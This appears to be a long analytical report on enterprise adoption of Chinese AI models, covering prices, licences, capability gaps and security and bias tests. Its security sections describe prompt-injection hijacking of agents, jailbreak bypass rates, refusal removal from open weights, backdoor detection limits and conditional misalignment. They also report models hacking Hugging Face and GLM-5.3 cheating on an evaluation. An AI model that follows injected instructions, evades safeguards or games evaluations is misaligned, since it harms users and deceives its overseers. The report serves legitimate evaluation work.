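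Google Cloud set 21 October 2026 as the retirement date for its managed versions of several DeepSeek and GLM models and Kimi K2 Thinking. It put one of OpenAI's open-weight models on the same list and told customers how to keep running the retired models themselves. Google was probably clearing out older models, so this is weak evidence that customers had turned against Chinese ones.

Hosts can't always use open-weight models for free. Willison (2026) quotes a clause in K3's licence that applies to businesses selling access to models. If such a business and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Fireworks are all far above that limit.

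In late August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. Reuters described the talks as at an early stage, according to the summary in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). One difficulty was checking the numbers, because the cloud company would both count the tokens and pay according to that count, as The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out. The two sides also had not agreed on who could access which data.

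The talks with Amazon led to a deal. 吕 (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* ("Kimi's revenue sharing with overseas cloud companies takes effect"), that Amazon's Bedrock platform had begun to offer K3 and would share revenue with Moonshot according to use, but didn't give the percentage. The article says Moonshot was still pursuing agreements with several overseas cloud companies, so the talks with Microsoft and Google had apparently not finished. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* ("Amazon announces Kimi K3 access as revenue sharing takes effect") says a Chinese developer has supplied the three global cloud giants on such terms for the first time, but of the three, it reports a launch only by Amazon.

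The deal makes K3 easier to adopt because companies that already buy from Amazon don't need a new supplier. But those companies have been able to use Kimi K2.5 the same way since February, so the deal alone is unlikely to sharply increase the number of companies using a Chinese model.

### What the developers earn

DeepSeek's revenue is almost useless for estimating how many companies use its models. A Chinese model can be widely used and still earn its developer very little. DeepSeek's models handled more than a fifth of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in June, but the company took in only about $10 million a month from January to July. If all of that came from businesses paying an average of $100 a month, DeepSeek would have about 100,000 business customers. At an average of $10,000 a month, it would have about 1,000.

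Low prices and free downloads help explain the small revenue, but DeepSeek doesn't appear to sell API access below cost. Nolan, citing The Information, reports that its API business had a gross margin of 82.9%, so direct costs were about 17 cents per dollar of revenue. The margin for the whole company was 44.6%, and DeepSeek had a net loss of 715 million yuan, or about $106 million.

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which projects current regular income over a full year, reached $300 million in June, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is about two and a half times DeepSeek's revenue pace. If hosts sold $1 billion worth of K3 services a year and paid Moonshot the full 30%, its revenue would double.

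Alibaba also wants to charge the biggest users of its models, The Next Web reports. Such charges could reduce the savings that attracted companies like Thomson Reuters to Chinese models, but would matter much less to a company that only tries K3 through its Amazon account.

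## What price and capability measurements show

Gartner's first reason for its forecast is that Chinese models are cheap and good enough. A monthly workload that costs $16,000 on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the best American models, costs $250 on Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. But since September 2026 OpenAI has sold a small model, GPT-6 Luna, that handles the same workload for $200, so companies can now get cheap AI without using a Chinese model.

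### Prices per token

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which make up the request and any attached documents, and for output tokens, which the model writes. Suppose a company sends a model a billion input tokens a month and gets back 200 million output tokens. With prices per million tokens, its monthly bill is

1,000 × input price + 200 × output price.

Nolan reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3-Flash in August at $0.15 for input and $0.50 for output. At those prices, the bill is $150 for input plus $100 for output, or $250.

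The table below shows what the same workload would cost on seven other models. The figures for the larger GLM-5.3 come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, those for Fable 5.2 from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and those for GPT-6.2 Astra from ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) gives the prices of those two models. The DeepSeek and Kimi prices come from 吕's *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* ("Zhipu's GLM-5.3 skips the trillion-parameter race for coding and cybersecurity") (2026), converted at 6.72 yuan to the dollar. 吕 gives only an output price for Kimi K3, so its total is a minimum.

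| Model | Developer's country | Date of price (2026) | Input, per million | Output, per million | Monthly workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | US | November | $8.00 | $40.00 | $16,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | US | November | $8.00 | $40.00 | $16,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | US | September | $2.00 | $10.00 | $4,000 |
| Kimi K3 | China | August | – | $14.90 | Over $2,980 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | August | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2,280 |
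| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | China | August | $1.34 | $4.02 | $2,140 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | China | August | $0.15 | $0.50 | $250 |
| GPT-6 Luna | US | September | $0.10 | $0.50 | $200 |

GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about 86% less than the two most expensive American models. According to Quartz, an OpenRouter analyst told CNBC in July that Chinese models were 60% to 90% cheaper than their top American counterparts, and these two still are. But they cost only 43% to 46% less than GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced model, and Kimi K3 costs about 50% more than Sol per output token.

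American and Chinese prices have been moving towards each other. On 4 August OpenAI cut the input price of an earlier Luna model from $1 to $0.20, and the new Luna is priced at half that. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below Fable 5.1. Meanwhile, DeepSeek raised its peak output price for V4 Pro from 6 yuan to 27 yuan on 13 August. The average output price of Chinese models rose from 12.2 yuan per million tokens in early 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that 吕 cites. She attributes the American cuts mainly to competition from models like Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. If she is right, Chinese models have made AI cheaper even for companies that don't use them, which gives those companies less reason to start using them.

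Open weights give Chinese models a further price advantage, because any host can run them and compete on price. ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 35 providers of that model on 12 October. Relace charged $0.04 for input and $0.50 for output, so the workload would cost $140 there, 30% less than with Luna. OpenInference had the lowest input price, $0.032, but charged $1.20 for output, which would bring the workload to $272, more than Z.ai itself charges.

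These prices can also change overnight. *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the output price of GLM-5.3 on that gateway rose from $1.40 to $3.60 on 14 November, while the input price rose by a fifth to $0.084. The change would have raised the cost of the workload from about $350 to about $804. Both totals are far below the cost at the August list price, so a company that budgeted from the list would still have spent less than planned.

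### From tokens to finished tasks

The price per token alone doesn't show what a company will pay for a finished task, because models need very different numbers of tokens to do the same work. Reasoning models in particular use many because they generate intermediate steps, which developers bill as output.

Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same nine tests and records how many tokens it produces. GLM-5.3 produced 170 million output tokens, compared with a median of 72 million for models in its price class. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash produced 150 million, compared with a median of 64 million in its class, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*. Both produced more than twice as many tokens as a typical rival, which would cancel out the savings from a price per token half as high. Both also scored far above the medians, so some of the extra output was probably useful.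 GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 on the combined index at an average cost of $0.09 per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68.

Kimi K3 also seems to use many tokens. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* that all its published benchmark scores come from its maximum effort setting, typically with many more tokens than Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol use on similar tests. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes both models as doing better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Chinese models don't always use more tokens, though. On Z.ai's own coding test, GLM-5.3 at its "High" setting wrote about 50,000 tokens per task, less than half as many as Claude Opus 4.8, and scored slightly better.

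The best public study of cost per completed task is an April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) looked for an American model of similar ability and price, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. It then compared the two models' costs on tasks that both solved correctly. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

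Token prices alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. DeepSeek charged $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output at the time, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, so the monthly workload would have cost $2,436 on DeepSeek and $1,650 on GPT-5.4 mini. Discounts for repeated input probably explain part of the difference. An agent sends the model its whole history at every step, and developers charge much less for text they have already processed and cached. Cached input cost $0.0145 on DeepSeek and $0.075 on GPT-5.4 mini. If all the input came from the cache, the workload would have cost about $710 on DeepSeek and $975 on GPT-5.4 mini.

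DeepSeek's cost advantage over similar American models is therefore modest and recent. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones on cost as well as performance. Fong's newspaper column put DeepSeek's cost per task at one thirty-ninth of Claude's. That figure and the modest advantage could both be right, because Claude is a stronger and much more expensive model than GPT-5.4 mini. A company that replaces a leading American model with a Chinese one saves a great deal, but much of that saving comes from using a weaker model, and the company could also save by switching to a weaker American one.

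Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, Sol scored 68.8% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, and cost about 80% less per task than Claude Fable 5, which scored 69.9%. Z.ai reports 66.9% for its GLM-5.3 on the same test. OpenAI and Z.ai each had reason to choose settings that flattered their own models, but the results suggest that a company could get most of GLM's savings by switching from Fable to Sol instead.

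Failed attempts also cost money. CAISI's comparison leaves them out, since it covers only tasks that both models solved. Suppose an attempt costs c in tokens, a person spends h worth of time checking it, and the model succeeds with probability p. If the company keeps trying until one attempt succeeds, the average cost of a finished task is

(c + h) / p.

A hypothetical cheap model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a better one costs $1.00 and succeeds 80% of the time. If software can check the results for free, a finished task costs an average of $0.17 with the cheap model and $1.25 with the better one. If each check takes $5 worth of an employee's time, the averages are $8.50 and $7.50. The two models cost the same when a check costs $2.60, or a few minutes of office work. Dividing the cost of an attempt and its check by the success rate, as these figures do, understates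 the cost of weak models, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

For a company that runs a model on its own servers, the main costs are hardware and staff. An Nvidia guide, summarised by overfeed.news, describes running GLM-5.3 this way. Even a compressed version needs about 464 gigabytes of graphics memory, which Nvidia provided by linking two of its DGX Station workstations. The pair generated at most 608 tokens a second, with 16 requests running at once. At 32 requests, the speed fell to 385 tokens a second and the average request took more than seven minutes.

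At top speed, the two machines could generate the 200 million output tokens in about four days. But Z.ai would do the month's work for $2,280, a small part of one engineer's salary. If the company kept the machines busy day and night, they could do roughly eight times as much work, for which Z.ai would charge about $18,000 a month. Only companies with heavy and steady use are likely to save money by running the machines themselves.

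### How far behind the best Chinese models are

CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. It used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

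On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 had a 50% chance of solving. On the tests DeepSeek chose itself, V4 had matched models that were only two months old.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of about six months. The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of work, as the individual scores (in percent) show.

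| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

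In science and mathematics, the Chinese models are at most about six points behind, partly because scores near 100% leave little room for a gap. On PortBench, they are more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so no developer could have trained a model on its questions. It is probably the best guide in the table to how the models would perform on unfamiliar software work.

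CAISI's findings warrant some suspicion because it belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, but it chose its tests for DeepSeek before seeing the results and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Researchers outside government get similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight index points in the first part of 2026.

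Those last two figures are consistent only if progress has sped up. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gain would take seven months. To gain eight points in four months, the best models must have been improving by about 24 points a year. The gap in months could therefore shrink even if the gap in ability stayed the same. Mowshowitz similarly says that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, "but the months are denser now," meaning that more progress happens in each month.

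Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the strongest evidence for a smaller gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that K3 beat both models in tests of building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce ran the headline *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

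That is probably too generous. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to the benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but Mowshowitz also expects K3 to do worse in practice than on tests. He estimates that it is at least four months behind, and his best guess is six. British and American government evaluators found K3 well behind the leading American models in cyber tests, which developers have less chance to prepare for.

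Some reports express the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October and called that the lowest on record, although Caixin Global (2026) had reported 2.7% in April from Stanford's annual AI Index. The two figures presumably use different measures. Both are consistent with a six-month lag, since two models can differ by a few percent on an overall score and by 30 points on a hard task.

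No known independent evaluation compares GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 with the American models of November 2026. Those American models were a large step forward. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, compared with 31.4% for Fable 5.1. The best estimate for late 2026 is that Chinese models are four to eight months behind American ones, and six to eight months seems more likely until Chinese developers release new models.

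### Which work needs the difference

For most office work, a lag of six months hardly matters. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* lists routine coding, summarising, data extraction and customer service as jobs that cheaper models can do. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. Companies' purchases suggest he has a point. Nolan reports that Fable 5, then Anthropic's best model, made up just 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Anthropic recommends starting with the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work.

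The difference matters for long jobs in which one mistake spoils everything that follows. One example is moving an old billing system to a new programming language. PortBench measures a similar task, and the best American model did nearly twice as well on it as the Chinese models. Another example is a workflow that passes through many programs. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and one that does so 97% of the time would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the first would complete a 50-step job without a mistake about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and the second only 22% of the time.

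Further training can close the gap on a specific task, as it did for Thomson Reuters, but most companies will choose among models without training them further.

None of this requires a Chinese model. The businesses that passed over Fable 5 mostly bought a cheaper model from Anthropic. GPT-6 Luna costs even less, though its quality is uncertain. OpenAI reports that Luna improves on its predecessor, while Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reports that Luna scored slightly worse than its predecessor in the only independent measurement published at launch. GLM-5.3-Flash ranked first of 173 models in its price class on Artificial Analysis's index, so it may well be better value than Luna. Either would probably be good enough for sorting emails or pulling dates out of invoices.

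### Licences

What a company may do with a downloaded model depends on its licence, and Chinese developers use different ones. DeepSeek released R1 and Zhipu released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as copies keep the copyright notice. Alibaba released its open Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is nearly as permissive and also grants patent rights, but kept its largest model of that generation, Qwen3-Max, closed. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security that Huxiu published in Chinese, lists permissive licences among the reasons Chinese models have spread abroad.

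Moonshot's terms are stricter, and it has tightened them over time. Its licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial products display the model's name. With K3, it added the clause that requires large hosts to make a separate agreement. That clause shouldn't directly affect a manufacturer that runs K3 for its own staff, because the manufacturer doesn't sell access to the model. It may still pay more if its host passes on Moonshot's share.

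Permissive licences also make embedded use harder to detect. The MIT and Apache conditions apply only when someone distributes a copy of the model. If a software supplier runs Qwen on its own servers and sells only the answers, these licences don't require it to tell customers which model it uses.

Developers don't always publish weights on the day they launch a model. Artificial Analysis listed both GLM-5.3 models as proprietary at their release in August, but by October ModelIndex.ai listed the Flash version as open-weight, with dozens of hosts selling it. A company that needs to run a model on its own servers may have to wait a few weeks for the weights.

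### American open-weight models

American developers offer open-weight models too. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released one in July 2026 that is designed for deep customisation. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family. It can afford to give models away because companies that run their own need chips, which Nvidia sells. Meta has released a new open model, and the start-up Reflection AI offers one called Beam.

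So far these releases have generally not matched Kimi K3's size or its popularity with developers, according to Nolan. Popularity matters because it brings more hosts, more tools and more people who know how to adapt the model. Size matters less for ordinary companies, since most of them can't run a model as big as K3. A smaller American model that runs on a bank's existing servers might suit the bank better, and its security department wouldn't have to assess the risks of using a Chinese model.

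Cheap American models are the bigger threat to the forecast, because most companies that use AI already have an account with an American developer. A company that runs the monthly workload on Luna for $200 could run it on GLM-5.3-Flash at Relace for $140, saving $720 a year. If testing the model and getting it through security and legal review cost $10,000, the company would need about 14 times that workload to recover the money within a year. But a company that needs a stronger model could save $1,720 a month by moving the workload from GPT-6 Sol to GLM-5.3, and would recover the same $10,000 in about six months.

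The savings therefore appeal most to the few heavy users. For the average company, a Chinese model has to take almost no effort to adopt, for example by being an option on a cloud account that its security department has already approved.

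## What security and bias tests show

Before a company approves a Chinese model, its security staff usually want to know where the company's data would go, how the model would behave, and whether anyone has tampered with it. The company can control where its data goes by choosing where to run the model. That choice has much less effect on the model's behaviour or the risk of tampering, because every host starts from the same weights.

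| Route | Does the Chinese developer receive the data? | Behaviour trained into the model | Possible tampering with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Yes | Remains, and the developer can add filters | Remains |
| Cloud host outside China | No | Remains, though the host can add safeguards | Remains |
| Company's own servers | No | Remains, though the company can retrain the model | Remains, though the company can cut the model off from the internet |
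| Embedded use | Depends on the supplier | Remains, unless the supplier has retrained the model | Remains |

### Where the data goes

DeepSeek's own service has a poor security record. According to VentureBeat, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database exposed in January 2025, and another firm, NowSecure, found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Both problems were in systems that DeepSeek ran, so they didn't affect a company using a copy of R1 in an American data centre. Model weights are just a file, so only the software around them can send data anywhere.

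A company that uses a gateway and wants to keep its data away from Chinese developers has to restrict which hosts may handle its requests. If the model is built into a supplier's product, the company has to ask the supplier which model it is and who runs it, and have the answer written into the contract.

### Hijacked agents

An attacker can hide instructions in emails, websites or documents that an agent reads. If the agent follows them, the attacker has hijacked it. CAISI says a hijacked agent might, for example, leak a user's private data or download malicious software.

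The best-known result, now out of date, comes from September 2025, when NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, published tests of three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on leading American models. NIST's announcement gives only this ratio, so the underlying rates could be 60% and 5%, or 6% and 0.5%. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself, so a company that hosted R1-0528 on its own servers would have had the same weakness.

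CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 had a much better result. CAISI put the model in a simulated office and hid attacks in invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the one that worked best against each model in each situation, and measured how often that attack succeeded in new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

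A company's choice among Chinese models now matters a good deal. GLM-5.2's result shows that not all of them are easy to hijack, but that result may not apply to DeepSeek or Kimi.

### Harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and users try to get around the refusals with specially worded prompts called jailbreaks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak in the 2025 tests, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

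GLM-5.2's results a year later were mixed. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

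*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards switched on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution. CAISI's results for the earlier GLM-5.2 support the same conclusion, but less strongly.

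Part of the difference arises because CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers run around them, and the Chinese models without any, since a company that downloads the weights gets none. That comparison is fair for a company running GLM on its own servers. A cloud host could add its own filters, and CAISI warns that hosted versions may give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. But anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals altogether, however well it resists jailbreaks.

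Weak safeguards mostly endanger people other than the company using the model. A manufacturer that uses GLM-5.3 to summarise its invoices isn't harmed if the model would also help a criminal, who can download it whether or not the manufacturer uses it. A company that puts the model in a public chatbot faces more risk, because the chatbot could give harmful answers under the company's name. Hijacking, by contrast, directly threatens any company whose agents read outside material.

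American models pose security risks too. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, the American company that stores many of the world's open models. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese open model helped with the defence. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 also violated instructions, during an evaluation by the testing firm Irregular.

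When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement promotes American AI and goes well beyond what a test of three models from one company can show. But CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack, which an agency simply producing propaganda would be unlikely to do. The measurements seem sound, and the politics mostly affects how officials present them.

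### Political censorship

Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many Chinese models avoid or distort subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. The extent depends heavily on the language. In late 2025 CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking questions in four languages and measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. NIST had earlier reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models did, but CAISI had since expanded its set of questions, so the two results aren't comparable.

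CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has no test of this kind, but *InfoOps Bench* (2026) offers evidence on 2026 models. It measures whether models will help spread political claims, including 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that Taiwan is independent in practice. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those based on the critical claims. The drop was 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3.

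Moving Kimi K3 to an American host would remove some of the censorship, but probably more than half would remain. A content filter on Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts, or 27.5%. If those blocks count as refusals, and K3 would have complied with every blocked prompt, the drop without the filter would still be about 36 points.

The evidence conflicts on whether DeepSeek-R1's censorship is built into the model. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a study called R1dacted, whose researchers ran their own copy of R1 and found that the censorship was in the model and not just in DeepSeek's app. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on Chinese subjects with those of mostly Western models. R1 stood out in all ten categories, but the version hosted by Amazon did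 not. On sensitive American subjects, neither version differed much from the rest. Amazon may have set up the model differently, or the two studies may have asked different kinds of questions. A company concerned about censorship should test the exact version it plans to use.

Tests with few questions can be very misleading. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared how often 46 models refused questions sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and similar questions on other subjects. With eight questions of each kind, Kimi K2 appeared to refuse the sensitive ones more often by 88 percentage points. With 32 of each, the difference was 9 points. For DeepSeek's V3 model, the difference fell from 75 points to minus 3. With only eight questions of each kind, one changed answer moves the result by 12.5 points.

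Counting refusals also misses answers that are fluent but slanted. The same researchers read four models' answers to 32 sensitive questions in Chinese. They found party propaganda in 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek-R1's. About a third of R1's answers also had factual errors, while GLM's were largely accurate.

Western models also show some bias of this kind. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This is probably because so much of the Chinese text available for training has passed through censorship, but that can't explain why some Chinese models refuse factual questions in English.

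Further training can probably remove much of the slant, since Thomson Reuters nearly doubled Qwen's score for political neutrality that way. But that score does not directly measure censorship, and few companies would pay for training on that scale. Cheaper methods may eventually exist. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the inner workings of different models and found a pattern of activity in both R1 and Qwen3 that it linked to agreement with the Chinese government. The researchers then turned the pattern up and down, which outsiders can do only with open weights, and scored the answers to 30 sensitive questions to measure how far it controls what the model writes.

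Training can spread a bias as well as remove it, as the security firm CrowdStrike found when it tested DeepSeek's code.

### Insecure code and sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether R1 wrote less secure code for customers the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike gave it 50 programming tasks and changed only a phrase saying whom the code was for, such as a bank or a group run by Uyghurs. There were 121 versions of the phrase, and each task was run five times with each phrase, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another AI model graded the code. A person checked 85 of the grades and found that the AI had identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

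R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The widely quoted "up to 50%" describes this rise of about 8 percentage points as a relative increase. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the code. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so DeepSeek's own filters could not have caused these results.

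Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects, with some reason, that CrowdStrike picked its worst result. CrowdStrike tested each phrase on 250 responses (50 tasks, five times each), so its 27.2% result is 68 responses, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the phrases had no effect, a result at least this bad would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time, so CrowdStrike should expect one or two among 120 phrases. However, it also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which would be harder to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike could easily settle the question by publishing the rate for every phrase.

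One attempt to repeat the result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz reports testing two of the phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and finding no noticeable difference. A second test, on 282 coding problems from a public security benchmark, also showed no noticeable difference.

These tests were probably too small to overturn CrowdStrike's finding. If a sensitive phrase really raised the share of vulnerable code from 19% to 27%, a test with 100 responses per phrase would find a statistically significant increase only about 28% of the time, and a test with 282 would find one about 64% of the time. The researchers also graded 85% of R1's code as vulnerable without a sensitive phrase, which left little room for an increase and suggests that their tasks or grading differed a lot from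 CrowdStrike's. They say that they lack a background in security and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method. The effect on R1 may well be real, but nobody has confirmed it independently.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It guesses that training R1 to follow the party line also taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that these associations affected its code. Earlier figures from the same research fit that explanation. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives a bad-code rate of about 23% for ordinary requests and more than 42% for requests that mentioned the Islamic State, a group to which hostility is not particular to Beijing.

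A version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed the same biases, often more strongly, so a company could encounter these biases even when using a model with an American name.

In May 2026 the American consultancy Booz Allen ran a similar test on four newer Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, and published its methods in a technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?*. When told that it was working for a US government agency, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote code with 130% more vulnerabilities. The increase was no more than 20% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5. Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude's code became more secure. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five.

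The Qwen result is large enough to take seriously, but the study has weaknesses. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs because the models refused many of the others. With five models and 27 phrases, that averages fewer than eight scored runs per combination. The appendix also reports that the Chinese models refused the China-related version of its political tasks "in all cases", but its chart puts DeepSeek's average refusal rate at 8%. Booz Allen also sells AI testing and works for the US government, which it advises to block Chinese models.

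### Whether anyone has planted a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and can trigger with a particular input. For example, a coding model might write safe programs for everyone except one named bank. No public evidence of a backdoor in a major Chinese model has emerged. Booz Allen and CrowdStrike came closest to looking for one, and neither reports finding one. Booz Allen writes that the models "did not generate backdoors", and Help Net Security adds that the evidence does not show deliberate insertion.

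This is weaker reassurance than it may seem. Both companies were testing whether certain phrases made code worse, which is different from searching for a secret trigger that could be any phrase at all. Suppose a tester sends n ordinary prompts and sees nothing wrong. The tester can then be 95% confident that the bad behaviour affects less than about

3 / n

of such prompts. With 30,250 prompts, the limit is about one in 10,000. A company that sends a million requests a day could still get 100 bad answers a day. The formula also assumes that the test prompts resemble the company's real ones, and whoever planted a backdoor would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

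Standard tests can miss such behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes experiments on models trained on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave normal answers to the standard test questions, even when much of the mixture was insecure code. But it gave harmful answers when an added instruction made the setting look like a programming job, and it gave more of them when it had been trained on more insecure code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved the same way, so the problem isn't specific to Chinese models.

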